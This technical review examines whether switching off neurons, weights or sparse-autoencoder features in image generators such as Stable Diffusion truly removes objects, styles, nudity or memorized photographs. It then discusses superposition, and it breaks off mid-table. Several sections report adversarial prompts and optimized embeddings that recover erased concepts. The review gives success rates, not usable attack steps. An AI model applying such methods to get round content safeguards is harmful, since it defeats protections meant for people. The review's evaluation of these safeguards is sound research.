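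## Can switching neurons off remove what a model has learned?

Switching off a small part of an image generator can stop it from drawing a known object, a painter's style or a memorized photograph in response to the ordinary prompt, but the content may still be in the model. In the most demanding test so far, researchers recovered nearly all the memorized pictures that one such method had seemed to remove. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tried this on a personalized subject, such as one user's dog. The nearest evidence concerns things the model learned in its original training.

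### Why restoring the weights doesn't count

Restoring the weights that Liu and colleagues switched off in a Cones model removes the subject, because the model is then the one that had never seen the photographs. Reversing any edit has the same effect. Putting back the old weights undoes DreamBooth, and deleting the new word vector undoes Textual Inversion. Neither step shows which parts of the personalized model the subject depends on.

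A real removal test starts with a model that can already draw the dog and switches off more of its weights, without using a record of what personalization changed. If setting a small group of weights to zero makes this dog vanish while other dogs still look normal, that is evidence that the model needs something in that group to draw this dog. Cones provides evidence that a group is sufficient, not that it is necessary.

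Two groups have come close to testing this. Liao and colleagues select concept neurons for personalized subjects, but retrain them instead of switching them off. Hintersdorf and colleagues switch units off to stop a model from copying training images, and suggest that future work could adapt their method to look for concept neurons.

### Removing known objects

Nguyen and colleagues tested removal on ten object categories with a method called CAD-Erase. Like their method for amplifying a concept, it estimates a weight's contribution as $w\,\partial J/\partial w$, but it switches off the weights with the highest contributions instead of the lowest. Here $J$ measures how far the concept's name moves the model's noise estimate:

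$$J=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{\text{empty}})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_{\text{target}})\rVert^2$$

The encoded name is $c_{\text{target}}$, and $c_{\text{empty}}$ is an empty prompt. The calculation keeps the noise estimate for the empty prompt fixed. As $J$ falls, the model's response to "English springer" (a breed of spaniel) becomes more like its response to an empty prompt.

For each category, Nguyen and colleagues switched off 0.1 percent of the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated 500 pictures and used the classifier ResNet-50 to label them. Recognition of English springers fell from 93.8 to 1.4 percent, while the average for the other nine categories fell from 76.4 to 71.9 percent.

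The U-Net has about 860 million weights, so the set, at a tenth of a percent, could hold up to 860,000. The number is probably lower because the search covers only linear layers, but the scale is no smaller than that of a Cones set, which has roughly 250,000 weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran two other methods on the same categories. UCE calculates new values for cross-attention weights so that the concept's name acts like a different word. ConceptPrune switches off weights in another part of the network. These are the averages over all ten categories:

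| Method | Erased category recognized | Other categories recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| CAD-Erase | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| ConceptPrune | 13.3% | 66.0% |
| UCE | 3.3% | 78.9% |

They hypothesized that a concept sits in a small number of weights, so that removing these would stop the model from generating the concept and leave other concepts unaffected. The results support the first prediction well, but the other categories lost between 3 points (when the target was golf balls) and 14 points (when it was garbage trucks). UCE erased the targets nearly as well with no average loss in other categories, so some of the damage seems to come from setting weights to zero rather than from garbage trucks being inseparable from the other categories.

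The classifier's label is also a narrow test. A picture counts as a successful removal if ResNet-50 no longer classifies it as an English springer, even if the diffusion model has drawn a different spaniel. That would be fine for someone who wants to remove one breed, but a picture with no dog in it would count the same.

The results for painting styles show more overlap. Nguyen and colleagues used LPIPS, a score for perceptual difference in which zero means no change, to measure how much the pictures changed. Removing Rembrandt changed pictures in his style by 0.320 and pictures in the styles of four other artists by 0.152. Across the five artists they tested, the change to other artists' styles was between about a quarter and just over half as large as the intended change. Removing either Rembrandt or Caravaggio could affect the other, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that some weights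 are used for many concepts.

### ConceptPrune and the feed-forward layers

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) looked for removable weights in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. These layers process each position in the developing image separately, after the attention layers have mixed in information from the prompt and from other positions. Each feed-forward layer computes a long list of hidden activations, then combines them through a second weight matrix, $W$. *ConceptPrune* switches off weights only in $W$.

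The method scores weights with a rule called Wanda, which other researchers developed for shrinking language models:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\lVert h_j\rVert$$

Here $\lVert h_j\rVert$ is the overall size of hidden activation $j$ across a set of prompts. A weight scores high if it is large and receives a strong input. To remove Van Gogh's style, Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" with prompts such as "a cat". They switched off a weight if it met two conditions:

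1. Its score for the Van Gogh prompts was among the highest in its row of the matrix.
2. That score was higher than its score for the plain prompts.

Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same for both sets of prompts, the second condition holds when $\lVert h_j\rVert$ is larger for the Van Gogh prompts. It therefore picks hidden units that respond more strongly to the style, and the first condition picks the largest weights leading out of them. Unlike CAD, the rule doesn't account for whether a weight makes the picture look more or less like a Van Gogh.

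Chavhan and colleagues repeated this selection at the early steps of generation, usually the first ten of 50, and switched off every weight selected at any of them. These made up 1 to 3 percent of the weights they considered, or about 0.12 percent of the model (around a million weights).

In pictures generated with these weights off, ResNet-50 recognized the erased objects 1.8 percent of the time on average and the preserved objects 80.4 percent of the time. For five artists, the average match between the pictures and prompts naming their paintings fell from 42.1 to 26.9 on a CLIP-based scale. On ordinary captions, image quality declined somewhat, with FID worsening from 14.5 to 16.9, and the match with the caption fell from 31.3 to 29.9.

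The method did much worse when Nguyen and colleagues reran it, with 13.3 percent of erased objects still recognizable and heavier losses elsewhere. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5, but the two versions are closely related. Chavhan and colleagues had chosen the share of weights and the number of steps separately for each concept, so their good results may depend on careful tuning.

When Chavhan and colleagues removed the English springer, a few related dog breeds disappeared too. Removing only a personalized subject, such as one particular springer, should be even harder, because it resembles other springers more closely than a springer resembles a setter.

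### Stopping a model from copying a photograph

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has memorized some of its training images and reproduces them almost exactly when given the original caption, whatever noise it starts from. A memorized photograph is a good test case because it is specific and researchers know exactly what it looks like. Hintersdorf and colleagues built NeMo for this problem. It switches off units in the cross-attention value layers, and it searches seven of the 16 layers. Those seven contain 5,760 value units.

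Hintersdorf and colleagues begin with a quick test for copying. They run only the first step of generation from several noise patterns and compare how the model changes each one. If the changes are very similar, the model will probably produce the same picture every time. They set the similarity cut-off using 50,000 captions that the model hasn't memorized.

The search for units then has two stages. In the first, they compute how unusual each unit's activation $a$ is for the memorized caption,

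$$z=\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the unit's average activation and its standard deviation on ordinary captions. They switch off the units with extreme values, starting at five standard deviations, and lower the bar until the signs of copying fall below the cut-off. At each round after the first they also add the most active units in each layer, since a unit that always varies a lot can be important without looking unusual.

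In the second stage, NeMo switches units back on, first one layer at a time and then one unit at a time. Units stay on if the copying doesn't return. This shrinks the median set of switched-off units from 26.5 to 4 for exact copies, and from 674.5 to 21 for "template" copies, where the model repeats a composition or an object but varies the details.

For exact copies, switching off those few units lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random units from the same layers left it at 0.80, so the choice of units matters a great deal. Cones lacks this kind of control. NeMo's intervention is also far smaller than any of the weight-based ones, since four value units have only 3,072 incoming weights in total.

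For 28 captions, switching off a single unit was enough to stop the copying. Some units are involved in copying many images, and two in the first layer account for 17 percent of the captions with exact copies, one mostly for pictures of people and the other for podcast covers. Hintersdorf and colleagues could switch off as many as 750 of the units they had found without a clear loss of quality on ordinary captions, so these units seem to matter more for copying than for generating images in general.

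### A style disappears, but dogs remain

Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) got much less encouraging results from switching neurons off in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, they tested whether their retraining method, TRuST, needed the retraining at all. Switching off the 23 neurons they had identified for "Van Gogh" removed the style but also worsened unrelated pictures, such as a realistic man. When they switched off all 14 neurons for "dog", the model still drew dogs.

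The TRuST paper concludes that the Van Gogh neurons also carry information about other things, and that information about dogs is spread across the whole network. Both conclusions are plausible, but the paper shows only sample pictures and reports no success rates. The way TRuST selects neurons also offers another explanation for the dog result. It selects a parameter if the absolute value of the gradient of the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the concept's name, is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Because this ignores the gradient's sign, the 14 neurons may include some that help the model draw dogs and others that hinder it. Switching off both kinds could leave the dogs largely unchanged.

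It is also unclear what Mansi and colleagues counted. They define a concept neuron as a single parameter in a query, key or value matrix, but they describe switching it off as zeroing an activation. If the gradients followed a bell curve, about 4.5 percent of the parameters, or about 1.4 million, would pass their threshold, not 14. They also plot gradients averaged over attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), so the counts might refer to heads.

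The test covered one set of 14 neurons, chosen by one rule. It shows that the model can draw dogs without those neurons, but not that every small set would fail. "Dog" is also a much broader target than "English springer", and a model has many ways to draw a dog.

Mansi and colleagues responded by retraining the selected neurons and choosing them again after every step, because the selection kept changing as the model changed. Unlearning one concept still damaged some others. Without a penalty for such damage, unlearning "dog" also degraded images of cats, but not of mountains or rocks. When they unlearned Van Gogh's style with the penalty, the score for that style fell from 0.883 to 0.183, but the score for the other things named in the prompt also fell, from 0.933 to 0.817. Most of that loss involved flowers, trees and similar subjects, which Van Gogh often painted.

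Other recent methods also use localization mainly to decide what to retrain. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds the linear modules that respond most to a concept and then retrains them. Li, Liu and colleagues argue that many earlier studies put more effort into finding the right parts than into changing them effectively. Some newer methods in their overview still switch parts of the model off. Forget-It-All removes feed-forward weights, much as ConceptPrune does, and NeurErase switches off cross-attention value units only during the early steps of generation.

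### Is the memorized picture still in the model?

The strongest evidence against removal comes from *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether a model that no longer copies a photograph from its original caption can still produce it from another input. All five researchers behind NeMo worked on the paper, which corrects their earlier claim that they could pinpoint where a model memorizes an image.

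The researchers first switched off either the neurons that NeMo selects or the feed-forward weights that the Wanda rule selects. They then searched for a text embedding (an encoded prompt, which doesn't have to match any real sentence) that would bring the image back. They counted an image as recovered if at least one of ten attempts produced a close copy.

| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Copied from the original caption | Copied from an optimized embedding |
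|---|---|---|
| Memorized images, unedited model | 98% | |
| Memorized images, after NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images, after Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Images the model hadn't memorized | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is essential because a search could in principle pack the whole photograph into the text embedding. A full embedding in this model contains 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, while the compressed form of a picture contains only 16,384. Recovering the photograph would then prove nothing about the model. But the same amount of searching failed to reproduce images that the model hadn't memorized, and reliably copying an arbitrary picture took at least ten times as much optimization. The edited models must therefore still have contained a good deal of information about the memorized photographs.

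The result also held in Stable Diffusion 2.0, although later models are less prone to memorize because developers removed more duplicates from the training data. After NeMo, the share of copied images rose from 6 to 100 percent when Kowalczuk and colleagues optimized the embedding. After Wanda, it rose from 0 to 53 percent.

Switching off more of the model didn't solve the problem. When the researchers used Wanda to remove 10 percent of the weights in its layers instead of 1 percent, the memorized images disappeared, but the model became much worse at generating pictures in general. With NeMo, they repeatedly found new embeddings that recovered an image and switched off the units those embeddings relied on, but the model remained vulnerable.

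NeMo therefore mostly removes the link between a caption and its photograph. This fits the earlier warning by Hintersdorf and colleagues that NeMo's units only trigger the copying. The model needs these units to copy the photograph from that caption, but it can still copy the photograph in other ways without them.

Retraining the whole model worked better. Kowalczuk and colleagues trained all its weights to generate similar but different pictures from the recovered embeddings, and afterwards the model reproduced only 2 percent of the memorized images. Ordinary image quality didn't suffer. Training a LoRA for the same purpose failed, which they take as a sign that removal needs changes throughout the network. That reading is reasonable, but the test somewhat favours their method because it used the same kind of search as the training.

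### How far do the methods agree on what to switch off?

If a photograph were stored in one small set of weights, a method for locating those weights should find the same set from any input that produces the photograph. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with 100 embeddings that all reproduce one memorized image. The embeddings were far apart, and the activations they caused in the network differed about as much as those for captions of different memorized images.

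They then ran each selection method on every embedding and compared the selected sets of weights in pairs, measuring agreement as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 except in the first layer, where it was about 0.6. NeMo's values are high partly because it selects nothing in three of the seven layers, and two empty sets count as perfect agreement.

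The sets for one image overlapped with each other about as much as the sets for different images did. The selection therefore depends heavily on something other than which photograph the model is about to copy. NeMo's own results already suggested this, because the same two units appeared for many different captions.

The comparison between NeMo and Wanda is weaker evidence because NeMo searches cross-attention value layers and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so the sets they find can't overlap. Kowalczuk and colleagues say that different methods identify inconsistent sets of weights for the same image, and NeMo does find units in only four of the layers it searches, while Wanda finds weights in all of its own. But both sets could be necessary for copying from a caption if they carry out different steps in the same process. Finding weights whose removal stops the copying therefore isn't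 the same as finding where the photograph is stored.

In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) found more agreement by looking at attention heads, which are larger parts of the model. Each cross-attention layer has several heads, each with its own share of the key and value units and its own attention map. Lian and colleagues scored each head by how much its map changes between the memorized caption and an empty prompt. In the first four layers, a few heads stood out for memorized images, while the scores for other images were much more even.

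Switching off the three highest-scoring heads in each of these layers reduced the average similarity to the training images from 0.512 to 0.158. Switching off the three lowest-scoring heads had almost no effect, and switching off three random heads had a moderate one. Switching off whole heads also weakened the match with the prompt, from 0.301 to 0.248. Subtracting only the part of each head's output that depends on the prompt reduced copying equally well and kept the match at 0.259.

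The selected heads contained 61 percent of the units that NeMo picks, and 77 percent when Lian and colleagues counted only the first four layers. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads per layer, so three random heads in a layer would contain about 37 percent of its units. The agreement is therefore about twice what chance would give, which supports the idea that a limited part of the network handles these captions.

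This agreement is coarse, though, because two methods can pick the same heads but different units inside them. Three heads in each of the first four layers hold 720 value units, whereas NeMo typically switches off 4 or 21.

The finding is also compatible with the recovery results, since Lian and colleagues tested their method with the memorized captions, not with embeddings optimized to get around it. They suggest that the early cross-attention layers are a bottleneck where the prompt first sets the picture's subject and layout. If so, a few heads could control how a caption leads to a photograph while the photograph's details remain spread over the rest of the network.

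### One image, one subject or a whole category

Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish between removing an image and removing a concept. Removing a memorized photograph of a car should leave the model able to draw cars, including similar ones, while removing the concept "car" should leave it unable to draw any. Methods for one task can fail at the other. ESD and Concept Ablation, two established methods for erasing concepts, left 98 and 97 percent of memorized images recoverable, respectively. So the 99 percent recovery rate after NeMo may not apply to objects and styles.

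Nguyen and colleagues tested this directly on objects, using two automated searches for prompts that would bring an erased object back. After CAD-Erase, churches returned in 40 and 48 percent of cases, parachutes in 46 and 56 percent, and tench (a fish) in 18 and 22 percent. UCE did about as well overall, with 50 and 60 percent for churches and 10 and 20 percent for tench. This shows that setting weights to zero can work about as well as recalculating them. Nguyen and colleagues also see the results as support for their view that a few weights store each concept, but if those weights stored everything the model had learned about churches, nearly half of the attempts to bring one back shouldn't have worked.

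A personalized subject falls between a single image and a whole category. The model has to draw the same dog running, swimming or wearing a hat, but removing that dog shouldn't harm its drawings of other dogs. In the closest published experiment, Lian and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on 2,500 captioned photographs until it memorized them. Suppressing the selected heads reduced the copying and harmed prompt matching less than earlier methods did. This suggests that the approach also works on material a model learned late. But the aim was to stop the model from copying the photographs, not from drawing what they showed.

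Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They could teach a model one dog with DreamBooth, then apply CAD-Erase, comparing "a V\* dog" with "a dog" instead of with an empty prompt. That would direct the search towards the weights that distinguish this dog from others. They would also need to run a control that switches off equally many random weights of similar size, and check that other dogs still look normal.

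Personalization would also make it easier to tell whether the dog was gone, because the edited model could be compared with the original model from before personalization. There is no such comparison for churches, since no otherwise identical copy of Stable Diffusion was trained without images of them. It is therefore hard to know how much the recovery of a church depends on information that the edit left behind. If the edited model relearned the dog from its photographs no faster and no better than the original, there would be little reason to think that anything specific to the dog had survived. If it relearned the dog much faster, the switched-off weights would have helped the model produce the dog, but much of what it had learned about the dog would still be stored elsewhere.

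## What does superposition say about storage, and what supports it in image generators?

Under superposition, a model stores a concept as a direction across many units, and it can hold more directions than it has units because the directions overlap a little. Researchers have shown this clearly in very small networks. In image generators, there is good evidence that concepts behave like directions shared across units, weaker evidence that the directions outnumber the units, and very little evidence about personalized subjects.

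### Three concepts in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat a layer's activations as a point in space, with one dimension for each unit. Each concept $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and the activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength $x_i$:

$$h=\sum_i x_iW_i$$

A layer with $m$ units has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. If their slight overlap is acceptable, the layer can store far more than $m$ concepts.

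The smallest useful example has three concepts and two units, with the directions 120° apart:

$$\text{cat}=(1,\,0),\quad \text{teapot}=(-0.5,\,0.87),\quad \text{bridge}=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

To measure how much of a concept is present, a later layer can multiply the activation by that concept's direction, unit by unit, and add up the results. The same calculation on any two of these directions gives $-0.5$, which is the interference between them.

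| Present | Activation | Readings for cat, teapot, bridge | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Cat and teapot | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A cat by itself is recovered exactly after a ReLU, a common step in neural networks, sets the negative readings to zero. A cat and a teapot together are each recovered at half strength, and all three concepts together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is present 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in 0.7 percent of cases. If each is present half the time, that rises to 50 percent.

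The first unit responds to all three concepts, and the second responds positively to teapots and negatively to bridges. Elhage and colleagues call units that respond to more than one concept polysemantic. Switching off the first unit removes the cat and reduces the teapot and the bridge to 0.75, so a unit can be necessary for one concept while also representing part of two others.

### When does sharing pay off?

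For a network without a ReLU and with equally important concepts, Elhage and colleagues describe the training error as roughly

$$L\sim\sum_i\bigl(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from leaving concepts out, and the second is the loss from interference. Giving two concepts a unit each and dropping the third gives a total loss of 1. The triangle adds nothing to the first sum but adds $6\times0.25=1.5$ to the second. Shortening the arrows can bring the total down to 1 but no lower, so this network gains nothing from superposition. With a ReLU, the triangle has zero loss as long as only one concept is present at a time.

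Elhage and colleagues found that small networks stored more concepts when each concept was absent more often. They trained the networks to compress five concepts of differing importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

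How often a concept occurs in the training data also affects whether it gets a direction. In the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent concepts tended to be better represented, and the length of a concept's direction was usually close to either 1 or 0, where 0 means the concept isn't represented. A user's own cat is rare or absent in the training data, so it should have no direction of its own, and the model would have to draw it by combining directions it already has.

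Elhage and colleagues warn that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic units alone are also weak evidence of superposition. Two concepts at right angles to each other, but at 45° to two units, would share both units without interfering. This isn't superposition, because there are only two concepts in two dimensions. Evidence of superposition has to show that there are more concept directions than dimensions, or that the directions overlap.

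### What this means for a single weight

Elhage and colleagues write about activations, but Cones switches off weights. The link is easiest to see in a simplified value matrix. Suppose each concept $c$ arrives from the text encoder in direction $u_c$ and the layer should respond in direction $v_c$. A simple matrix that does this is

$$W=\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top},\qquad W_{ij}=\sum_c u_{c,i}\,v_{c,j}$$

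A single weight is then a sum of small contributions from every concept that uses text coordinate $i$ and output $j$. Setting it to zero removes all of those contributions. If the value matrices in real models are anything like this, a concept neuron in the Cones sense can't be specific to one subject.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the directions

Researchers can't read the directions off the units, so they train a sparse autoencoder to find them. It takes an activation $x$, computes a longer list of feature strengths $z$, keeps only the $k$ largest and tries to rebuild $x$ from those:

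$$z=\text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. In the example with three concepts, most nonzero activations would lie on one of three lines from the origin, because the concepts rarely coincide. If only one feature can be active at a time, the best reconstruction uses one feature for each line, which recovers the original directions.

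In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, with 5,120 features per block. They generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. During generation, they transferred the strongest features from one picture to the other, and then did the same with the block's ordinary neurons. For the same amount of change to the picture, features brought the result closer to the intended prompt than neurons did in eight of nine kinds of edit, all except deleting objects. We would expect this if concepts are directions that don't line up with single neurons.

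In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) looked for features that identify particular objects in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on 20 objects and 50 styles. They scored each feature by its share of the total activation on pictures with the object, minus its share on other pictures. A simple classifier could recognize an object during most steps of generation using an average of 1.9 features per object. But equally small sets of random features also did much better than guessing, so information about the objects isn't confined to the features with the highest scores.

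Cywiński and Deja then suppressed the selected features. This removed the target style in 96.76 percent of pictures, and the classifier still recognized 98.70 percent of the other styles. It removed the target object in 84.23 percent of pictures, but the classifier recognized only 76.78 percent of the styles in the same test. Removing an object also damaged unrelated styles, even though the directions were chosen to separate the concepts.

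A direction's effect also changes during generation. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. At the first step, when the picture is still noise, the active features already predicted roughly where objects would appear. The overlap between the predicted and actual areas was about 26 percent of their combined area. Adding a "cartoon" feature midway gave the picture a cartoon look. Adding the matching feature at the start rearranged the scene without changing its style, and adding one near the end changed only fine texture.

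### Does removing one concept disturb others?

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026, *OrthoEraser*) test shared storage more directly. They find the sparse-autoencoder features for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, subtract those features' contribution from the activation and run the result through the encoder again. If the feature directions were at right angles, the strengths of the other features would stay the same. Most barely change, but some change a great deal. Shi and colleagues call the features that change a great deal "coupled" and adjust the edit so that it has no component along their directions.

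In the three-concept example, this would mean erasing the cat while protecting the teapot. Subtracting $(1, 0.58)$ from a cat's activation of $(1, 0)$ brings the cat's reading to 0 and leaves the teapot's at −0.5. But the bridge's reading rises from −0.5 to 0.5, so a prompt for a cat now activates the bridge at half strength. Protecting both the teapot and the bridge would leave no direction for an edit. The autoencoder used by Shi and colleagues has 3,072 features for 768 dimensions, so the method can't protect all the other features either, only the ones that matter most.

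The coupling is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. No more than 768 directions can all be at right angles to each other in 768 dimensions, so an autoencoder with 3,072 features must have some that overlap, however the image generator stores its concepts. The measured shifts therefore show only that the autoencoder's features overlap, which may not be true of the model's own concepts.

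A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures for a set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, and 5 after the protected edit. Suppressing only the coupled features left 604, about the same as suppressing random features (598), but clearly worsened pictures for ordinary prompts. The coupled features therefore seem to matter for image quality but not for nudity.

### Are OrthoEraser's quality scores comparable?

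Shi and colleagues report an FID of 1.15 for their method, against 16.64 for the next best, where FID compares the edited model's pictures with the original model's. The older methods' scores are identical to those in *A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025), so Shi and colleagues most likely copied them from that paper.

He and colleagues used 3,000 pictures. FID is higher for small samples, and it falls sharply if both models start from the same noise, because each pair of pictures is then nearly identical. A difference in either setting could explain much of the gap between 16.64 and 1.15. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, is a safer comparison, though the older methods' figures for it also match the published ones. The score was 31.34 for the original model and 31.33 after the edit, which suggests the edit hardly affected ordinary prompts.

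The same problem affects the comparison meant to show that protection helps. Shi and colleagues report 17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64 for suppressing the nudity features without protecting anything. These are exactly the results He and colleagues published for suppressing 20 features in the ninth block of the text encoder. Shi and colleagues chose layer 10 for their own method, and when they applied it at layer 9, they also counted 17 detections. If the layers are numbered the same way, the drop from 17 detections to 5 may come from changing the layer rather than from protecting the coupled features.

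### Rotating weights against shrinking them

If concepts are directions, rotating a layer's weights should change a concept more than shrinking them. In *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried both on the cross-attention key and value matrices, the weights that Cones probably searches. They use yet another definition of "neuron", the whole list of weights leading out of one text coordinate.

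| Change to the matrices | Effect on pictures of a cat |
|---|---|
| Multiply every weight by 0.5 | Barely visible |
| Rotate all the neurons together by a small amount | The cat clearly changes |
| Rotate each neuron separately | Image quality drops sharply |

Halving the weights is a large change that moves them as far as rotating every neuron by about 29° would, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the contrast. Rotating all the neurons together preserves the angles between them, and therefore the angles between the outputs for different words. The rotation changes how those outputs line up with the later layers, which haven't been rotated. This fits the view that later layers recognize a concept by the direction of the signal.

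The test covers only one concept, and Sun and colleagues present the results as sample pictures. It also can't show that a cat has its own direction, because it applies the same rotation to the output for every word. It supports the part of the superposition account that says concepts are directions, but doesn't show that concepts outnumber the dimensions.

Sun and colleagues apply the idea to erasure. They calculate a rotation that moves an unwanted concept onto a substitute while moving other concepts as little as possible. They found that when there are several unwanted concepts, the requirements can conflict and weaken the erasure. To avoid this, they rotate the whole space that the unwanted concepts span instead of matching each one to its own substitute.

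### Erasing a concept with one feature

The result in *A Single Neuron Works* seems to fit superposition worst. The paper trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 3,072 features of which 32 are active at a time. It used 100 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned nudity, and ranked the features that were active for the nudity prompt in each pair but never for the other. Suppressing only the top feature cut nudity detections from 646 to 25, and suppressing the top 20 cut them to 17, so the top feature accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

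However, this "neuron" is a unit of the autoencoder, not of Stable Diffusion. To suppress it, He and colleagues subtract a multiple of its direction from the prompt's text features:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\lambda z\,d$$

Here $d$ is the feature's column in the decoder, $z$ is the feature's strength for words associated with nudity, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the edit. Because $d$ has 768 entries, the edit can change all 768 units. In the example with three concepts, erasing the teapot this way changes both units even though the teapot is only one feature. The result therefore agrees with superposition, under which a concept should correspond to one direction rather than one unit. The stored shifts in Cones 2 add a direction instead of subtracting one.

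The edit is made before the prompt reaches the noise predictor, so it provides little evidence about where that network stores information about bodies. Prompts designed to get around the erasure still succeeded in 42.6 percent of cases on the harder of two tests, down from 98.7 percent for the original model. Kowalczuk and colleagues had similar success recovering memorized photographs. The approach also worked less well for violence, which the detector found in 40.1 percent of pictures before the edit and 17.7 percent after. Violence is probably too varied a concept to be represented by one direction in this dictionary.

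### Are the features the model's own?

A count such as 1.9 features per object depends on how researchers train the autoencoder as well as on the image model. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) started with an ordinary autoencoder and trained it further with labels, rewarding it for using one assigned feature per concept. Before this, the highest score of any feature for "flowers" was 0.0166, and many other features scored about the same. Afterwards, one feature stood out at 0.0404, though Stable Diffusion itself hadn't changed. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) instead trains an autoencoder to keep each concept spread over several features, grouped by concept.

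Training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. He and colleagues trained theirs on 30,000 prompts chosen largely for unsafe content, which made it more likely to devote a feature to nudity. An autoencoder trained on ordinary captions might have split the concept across several features or missed it.

The features that Surkov and colleagues learned from SDXL Turbo's single-step process also worked, without further training, in the base model SDXL, which takes many steps. The two models are closely related, but this is still some evidence that the features aren't just quirks of the autoencoder's training data, which would be unlikely to transfer this well.

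Successful editing is weaker evidence, because many directions can change a picture in the intended way. Surkov and colleagues also tried skipping the autoencoder and copying the whole difference in activation between two pictures. They found this "highly effective", and their feature-based edits produced increasingly similar results as they transferred more features. The features allowed finer control, but a successful edit doesn't show that the model divides the activation into those parts.

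Blocking a feature also leaves other ways to produce the concept. Cywiński and Deja reported that SAeUron's erasures held up well against prompts optimized to defeat them. When Cassano and colleagues repeated such an attack on objects, SAeUron's rate of successful erasure fell from 83.7 to 34.2 percent. The rate for their own method, which uses one feature per concept, fell from 97.6 to 57.5 percent. These attacks should have failed if each feature were the only way to produce its object.

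### Directions between personalized models

None of these experiments involves a personalized subject. The closest evidence comes from *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, in which Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 60,000 copies of one image generator, each on a different person. They treated each copy's weight changes as a point in a high-dimensional space, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points varied most.

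Identity varied smoothly along these directions. A new point in the space gave a working model of a person who doesn't exist, and a single photograph was enough to find a point for someone new. Moving a model along one direction added a beard while keeping the person recognizable. The same coordinates describe every person in this space, and the beard direction runs across many weights, which is hard to reconcile with each person having a private set of weights.

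The regularity may come partly from the setup, since all the models started from the same weights, were trained in the same way and learned the same kind of subject. Models of unrelated objects, each trained with different settings, might look much less orderly. The study also retrained the models' weights, whereas Cones switched weights off. The study shows that identities share directions, but not that the directions outnumber the dimensions, so it supports shared storage of personalized subjects more strongly than superposition in the strict sense.

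## Do the concept-neuron results fit dedicated neurons or superposition better?

The results fit shared storage better than dedicated neurons, though not decisively. Much of the evidence comes from other methods and other kinds of concept, and some of the points on which the two accounts differ most remain unmeasured. Superposition is also usually a claim about activations, while Liu and colleagues switch off weights, so the two don't correspond directly.

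### What would it mean for concepts to share weights?

Concepts can share units without sharing weights. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each concept has its own input. The weights from the cat's input serve only the cat, even though they feed the same units as the teapot's weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) consider it natural to split such a network into one mechanism per concept, each corresponding to one column of the weight matrix.

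Stable Diffusion has no separate input for each concept, so each key or value weight handles all the words. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a word has two features and the layer has one output. The cat's features are (1, 1) and its output should be 0.8. The teapot's features are (1, −1) and its output should be 0.2. The weights 0.5 and 0.3 achieve both, and they are the sum of a part for the cat and a part for the teapot:

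$$(0.5,\,0.3)=(0.4,\,0.4)+(0.1,\,-0.1)$$

| Change | Weights | Output for cat | Output for teapot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
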